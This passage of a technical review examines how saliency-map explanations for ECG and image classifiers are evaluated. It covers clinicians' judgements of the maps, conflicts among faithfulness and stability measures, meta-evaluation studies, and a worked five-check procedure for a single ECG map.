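In the breast MRI study described earlier, whether a method could beat a random ranking depended heavily on the choice of replacement. Poolpol and colleagues say that the choice between tracking the predicted class and tracking the true class has a similar effect. Suppose a network mistakes a benign lump for cancer. Removing the evidence for cancer lowers the predicted probability of cancer and raises that of a benign lump. The same map then scores well if the test tracks the predicted class and badly if it tracks the true one. The two versions agree whenever the network is right, so the choice matters most for networks that make many mistakes.

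### What clinicians make of the maps

According to Arends and colleagues, Riek and colleagues (2024) asked clinicians to rate saliency maps for a network that detects blocked coronary arteries from ECGs recorded before the patient reaches hospital. The average rating was slightly above neutral, at 0.66 on a scale from −3 to +3.

Other doctors were more negative. Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023), in *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, showed doctors Grad-CAM maps of a network that predicts a patient's sex from an ECG, and concluded from their feedback that the maps gave no meaningful information and were not useful in the clinic. This was a hard test because doctors don't normally read a patient's sex from an ECG, so they had little to compare the maps with.

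The review *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* describes clinicians' response to saliency maps as mixed. They often find the maps somewhat helpful, mainly as reassurance, but the maps rarely change patient care. That reassurance is useful only if the maps look worse when the network is wrong. A method that highlights the QRS complex on every ECG would reassure a doctor equally whether the diagnosis was right or wrong.

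Expert approval is also a poor substitute for testing. When Storås and colleagues compared nine methods, the experts' judgements disagreed considerably with the results of altering the input. Expert judgement and input alteration measure different things, and neither is a perfect standard, so the method doctors like best may not be the most faithful one.

An attribution map shows which parts of the ECG influenced the network's prediction but leaves the doctor to guess why they mattered. A highlighted T wave could mean that the wave is too tall, has an unusual shape or ends too late. Arends and colleagues propose a scale of explanations from 0 to 5 and put attribution maps at level 1. Level 2 shows how a change to the ECG would change the prediction, for example that shortening the interval between the P wave and the QRS complex raises the network's confidence in a normal rhythm. Level 3 names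 the feature, and the highest levels give reasons as an expert would. Arends and colleagues suggest reaching levels 2 and 3 with counterfactual explanations, which show an altered version of the patient's ECG that the network would classify differently, but they didn't test any.

Clinicians may not want them, though. Beck and John showed medical professionals an example of each kind of explanation. One coloured important stretches of the trace red and unimportant ones green, and the other placed the patient's ECG beside an altered version that the network would call normal and an average trace for the predicted arrhythmia. All five who replied preferred the coloured trace because it clearly showed which parts of the ECG mattered to the network. This result is only suggestive, since five people with no real preference would all choose the same option about one time in 16. The survey also did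 not ask which display helped them notice a wrong diagnosis.

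## Where the quality measures agree and conflict

Grad-CAM can rank as the best or the worst method for explaining an ECG classifier, depending on the quality measure. Each measure holds different things fixed, so it detects different kinds of noise. The table's last column gives the extra work needed to assess one saliency map of a 3,600-sample ECG.

| Measure | Held fixed | Good scores go to | Noise it can miss | Extra classifier runs |
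|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral entropy | Everything (one finished map) | Maps with power at few frequencies | Smooth errors, highlights in the wrong place | None |
| Expected frequency | Everything (one finished map) | Smooth maps | Smooth errors, highlights in the wrong place | None |
| Map entropy | Everything (one finished map) | Maps with high scores on few samples | Random spikes that dominate the total | None |
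| Combined singular-value score | Classifier, input, method | Maps that differ between classes without large cancelling scores | Random spikes in a different place for each class | One new map per class |
| Deletion and insertion | Classifier, map | Maps that rank influential features first | Noise below the top scores | 3,601 for each curve |
| Infidelity | Classifier, map | Scores that predict changes in the output | Errors that cancel within regions that change together | One per random change, plus one |
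| Weight randomisation | Input, network design, method | Maps that change | Noise that differs between the two maps | One new map per random network |
| Repeated runs | Classifier, input, method | Maps that stay the same | Fixed artefacts | One new map per run |
| Maximum sensitivity | Classifier, method | Maps that barely change when the input barely changes | Fixed artefacts | One new map per altered input |
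| Retraining | Input, network design, method | Maps that agree between networks | Artefacts in every network's map | One training run and one new map per network |

The plain gradient needs one forward and one backward pass to compute a new map, while Shapley sampling with 25 orderings needs about 90,000 runs. Deletion takes much less computation with segments, since a curve for 36 segments needs only 37 runs.

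### Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad on ECGs

Grad-CAM had the lowest spectral entropy in the comparison by Kelly and Blake. But when Arends and colleagues replaced the points that each method scored highest, the classifier's AUROC was 0.92 with Grad-CAM's points replaced and only about 0.50 with SmoothGrad's.

This comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different networks and data (ten seconds of trace in the first, a single median beat in the second). The results are also compatible, since a coarse map has low spectral entropy wherever its peak falls. Arends and colleagues could test this on their own data by computing the spectral entropy of their 1.5 million maps, which would take no further classifier runs. The SmoothGrad maps would be especially interesting, because Kelly and Blake didn't include that method.

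SmoothGrad's results also seem to conflict. It did best on altered inputs and on retraining, where maps from different networks had an average correlation of 0.82, but its maps still correlated somewhat with the originals after all the weights were randomised. If the shape of the heartbeat accounted for 30% of the variance in every SmoothGrad map, even for a random network, the correlation after randomisation would be 0.30. The heartbeat would also contribute 0.30 of the 0.82 between retrained networks. The other 0.52 would come from the remaining 70% of the variance, giving a correlation of 0.52/0.70, or 0.74, for the rest of the map. A method can therefore do poorly on the randomisation test even if most of its map reflects what the networks learned.

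### Testing the measures

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed a design from psychological testing that checks whether different examiners give the same marks. They treated each image as an examiner that ranks the explanation methods. They applied four explanation methods, plus an edge detector that ignores the classifier, to one classifier of small photographs, using 10,000 test images.

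Changing the order of pixel removal almost reversed the ranking. Removing the highest-scored pixels first put either the gradient multiplied by the input or a version of SHAP at the top, depending on the replacement colour. Removing the lowest-scored pixels first put the edge detector among the best and the gradient multiplied by the input last.

Negative scores explain part of this reversal. When a method gives negative scores, removing the lowest-scored pixels first removes the strongest evidence against the class rather than the least important pixels. The methods with negative scores did worse than a random order on the full test set, where the network was nearly certain of most images, but did better than random, as they should, on the 1,600 images that the network classified with a confidence of 0.8 or less.

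To measure how consistently the images ranked the methods, Tomsett and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means the same ranking on every image, and 0 means random rankings. With thousands of images and no ties, alpha is almost the same as the average rank correlation between two images. The highest alpha was 0.48, and researchers often regard anything below 0.65 as unreliable. With five methods, two rankings have a correlation of 0.5 if, for example, the first and third methods trade places and so do the fourth and fifth.

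The average ranking can be right even when alpha is low. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) describes the ideal as the same ranking on every image, but different methods may explain different images best. A low alpha matters more to a cardiologist reading one ECG, because the method with the best average may not have produced the best map for that patient.

The measures also agreed poorly with each other. One measure correlates each pixel's score with the effect of changing that pixel alone. Its correlation with the highest-first deletion score ranged from 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the explanation method. Even deletion scores that differed only in the replacement colour had correlations between 0.57 and 0.77. Tomsett and colleagues present these results as an illustration from one classifier, not as a general rule.

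Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, tested ten measures with a tool called MetaQuantus. Nobody knows the correct saliency map for a neural network, so MetaQuantus tests a measure by disturbing the input or the weights and checking how the measure responds. The scores and the ranking of explanation methods should stay the same after a tiny disturbance that leaves the predicted class unchanged, and the scores should get worse after a large one that changes the class. The overall result averages four such checks and runs from 0 to 1.

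The table gives some of the ImageNet results. Where a cell has two values, the first is for disturbed inputs and the second is for disturbed weights. Faithfulness correlation compares a map's scores with the effect of blanking random sets of pixels.

| Measure | Overall | Ranks unchanged after a tiny disturbance | Scores worse after a large disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-flipping | 0.70 | 0.71, 0.72 | 0.57, 0.86 |
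| Weight randomisation | 0.70 | 0.97, 0.95 | 0.72, 0.54 |
| Maximum sensitivity | 0.61 | 0.94, 0.92 | 0.45, 0.02 |
| Map entropy | 0.56 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.23, 0.12 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.48 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.47, 0.55 |

Faithfulness correlation scored barely better than random numbers would. A measure that returned random numbers would score 0.46 overall, the average of 0.33 on the ImageNet test and about 0.5 on each of the other three checks. The ImageNet figure is 0.33 because the test ranked three explanation methods, and a random reshuffle leaves one of the three in its original rank on average. Faithfulness correlation may have scored low because it relies on random sets of pixels, in which case using more sets would help.

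Map entropy ranked the methods in exactly the same order after every tiny disturbance, but it gave a worse score after a large one in only 23% and 12% of cases. This assumes that Hedström and colleagues counted higher entropy as worse, which needs checking because sparseness, a related measure, got worse in 65% and 40% of cases. Spectral entropy was not among the ten measures, but it too uses only the finished map, so it could well be as consistent and respond weakly to large disturbances.

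Hedström and colleagues warn that a reliable measure is not necessarily valid, since it can give the same wrong result every time.

### How often the rankings change

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, compared 17 explanation methods using 20 measures on photographs, 3D scans and point clouds. They tested whether measures of the same quality, such as faithfulness, gave a method more similar ranks than chance would. On photographs, they did in only about 27% of cases for DeepLIFT, occlusion and two other methods, but in a large majority for KernelSHAP and GradientSHAP. The test has little power with so few ranks, so it doesn't prove that the measures disagreed in all of the other 73%. Agreement also doesn't mean that a method did well, since the measures mostly agreed in ranking KernelSHAP poorly.

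GradientSHAP consistently ranked near the top for faithfulness and stability, and Klein and colleagues recommend trying it first. But on the ECG networks of Arends and colleagues, SmoothGrad and three other methods did better than GradientSHAP when the test altered the input. The rankings in Klein and colleagues' larger benchmark carried over well between datasets but not between types of data, and the benchmark included no time series such as ECGs.

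Klein and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM maps scored as more complex than most on their three measures of complexity, although the maps look smooth and localised. Spectral entropy gave the opposite result on ECGs. The measures also disagreed on the invented maps, where spectral entropy was lower for the broad hump and map entropy was lower for the narrow one.

*DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, found strong correlations among five measures of faithfulness, including faithfulness correlation and a deletion-type score. Infidelity did not correlate with the other measures, perhaps because it depends on the scale of the saliency scores.

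Results differed in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), which turns explanations into a predictor and tests how well it reproduces the original model's outputs on unseen data. Across 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split, this measure's rankings of four explanation methods had an average rank correlation of 0.452 with those from faithfulness correlation and 0.433 with those from infidelity. With four methods, a correlation of 0.4 can mean that the best method on one measure comes third on the other.

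Baer and colleagues tested a deletion-type score on artificial time series of 150 values, each with a shape such as a pulse or a sine wave hidden in noise at a known position. The shape was twice as tall or twice as long in one class as in the other. The score often contradicted the overlap between the saliency map and the shape's true position, and the two measures were only weakly correlated.

The shape's known position is an imperfect standard, though. If the shape lasts 30 steps in one class and 60 in the other, a network needs only 31 steps of it to identify the longer class. A faithful map could then leave out almost half of the longer shape and get a lower overlap score.

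*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) edits language models to obtain pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations, then counts how often a measure gives the faithful one the better score. Guessing would be right half the time. Researchers could build a similar test for ECGs by training a network to rely on an artificial mark in the trace.

### Conflicts without measurement error

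Two measures can disagree even when neither has any error. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows this for infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is how much the output falls when only the highlighted part is kept, so a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness is how much the output falls when the highlighted part is removed, so a large fall is good.

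Suppose an ECG classifier starts at a probability of 0.1, adds 0.5 if the trace contains at least one early beat, and adds 0.3 for an unusual T wave. A trace with two early beats and an unusual T wave gets 0.9. Map A highlights one of the early beats, and map B highlights the T wave.

| Map | Output with only the highlight | Sufficiency | Output without the highlight | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
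| A (one early beat) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B (T wave) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Map A scores better on sufficiency, and map B on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is underspecified, so users have to justify their choice of measure by the purpose of the explanation. A cardiologist who wants enough evidence to confirm an alarm would choose sufficiency. A developer who wants to know what happens when an electrode loses part of the signal would choose comprehensiveness. The argument is convincing for conflicts like this one, but it doesn't justify using a measure whose rankings change at random.

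### One score or several

A developer choosing among dozens of settings needs a single number, and averaging several measures can reduce their individual errors. How much averaging helps depends on whether the measures capture the same thing. The formula for averaging repeated runs also applies here. If four measures on a common scale have an average correlation of 0.5, what they share accounts for 80% of the variance of their average, compared with only 31% if the average correlation is 0.1.

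An average can also hide the information a user needs most. A method that ranks first on smoothness and tenth on altered inputs has the same average rank as one that ranks fifth and sixth. Closely related measures also distort the average, because the five that agreed in *DocXEval* would together have five times the weight of infidelity. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) looks for this kind of redundancy and notes that researchers knew very little about it.

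Relying on one measure is also risky. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong map that can score better than leading methods on existing measures.

Klein and colleagues suggest reporting each method's average rank with the standard deviation across measures, which at least shows the disagreement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several diverse measures and reporting where they conflict. Another option is to report the worst result. The class-adjusted score that Baer and colleagues use does this when there are two classes, because subtracting half the gap between the class scores from their average gives the lower score. That number is easy to interpret because neither class scores below it.

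The evidence favours averaging only measures that test the same property and correlate well, and reporting the rest separately. Weight randomisation should stay out of any average, because a method that ignores the classifier could offset a poor score on that test by producing smooth maps.

### Five checks on one ECG map

Suppose a classifier assigns a probability of 0.93 that a ten-second ECG contains a premature ventricular beat. The GradientSHAP map has its highest peak on the premature beat and a smaller peak on the normal beat before it.

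Repeat runs should come first, because sampling noise can distort every later check. If two runs with different random seeds have a correlation of 0.6, 40% of each map's variance is sampling noise, and averaging 13 runs reduces this share to 5%. If the smaller peak disappears from the average, it was sampling error; otherwise it comes from the classifier or from something fixed in the method, such as the baseline. If the correlation between runs stays near zero even with many more samples per run, the map has no stable pattern to interpret. The reader can skip this check for DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM.

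The next check compares the averaged map's spectral entropy with 10.20 bits, the value for white noise. A result of 8.1 bits rules out pure white noise but doesn't show whether the peaks are in the right place. If the result is near 10.20 and the runs disagreed, the map is probably noise. If the runs agreed, sampling noise can't explain the result, and the map may consist of a few narrow spikes or the fine-grained variation in the classifier's gradients. A result of 1 or 2 bits is a reason to check whether the software stretched the map from a handful of values.

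For the third check, the reader computes maps for several networks with random weights, averaging enough runs to make them equally repeatable. Suppose these maps correlate at 0.30 with each other because they all partly follow the shape of the trace. If the trained network's map correlates with them at only 0.05, training changed the map, and sampling noise is too small to explain the difference. If the correlation is also about 0.30, the test can't distinguish the trained network's map from a random network's, so the map is poor evidence of what the network learned. If the random networks also produce the smaller peak, that peak probably follows the shape of the trace.

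The fourth check replaces one beat at a time with a straight line and records the new probability.

| Early beat replaced | Beat before it replaced | Another ordinary beat replaced | What the reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.90 | The network probably relies on both highlighted beats |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.90 | The smaller peak may be an artefact, or another beat can take that beat's place |
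| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | No single beat is necessary, so the main peak has no support yet |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.28 | The straight line itself may disrupt the network, so the reader should try another replacement |

In the second and third cases, replacing several beats together would show whether one beat can stand in for another.

Finally, a cardiologist marks the important part of the trace without seeing the map. If the mark covers the early beat and the first row of the table applies, the map can help the cardiologist check the alarm, and the smaller peak shows that the network also uses the beat before it. If the mark is elsewhere, the map may still be right about the network, and the developer should investigate why the network relies on other evidence. If the mark matches the main peak but replacing the early beat changed nothing, the agreement is weak evidence, because early ventricular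 beats are often unusually large and a map that only follows the height of the trace would highlight the same place.
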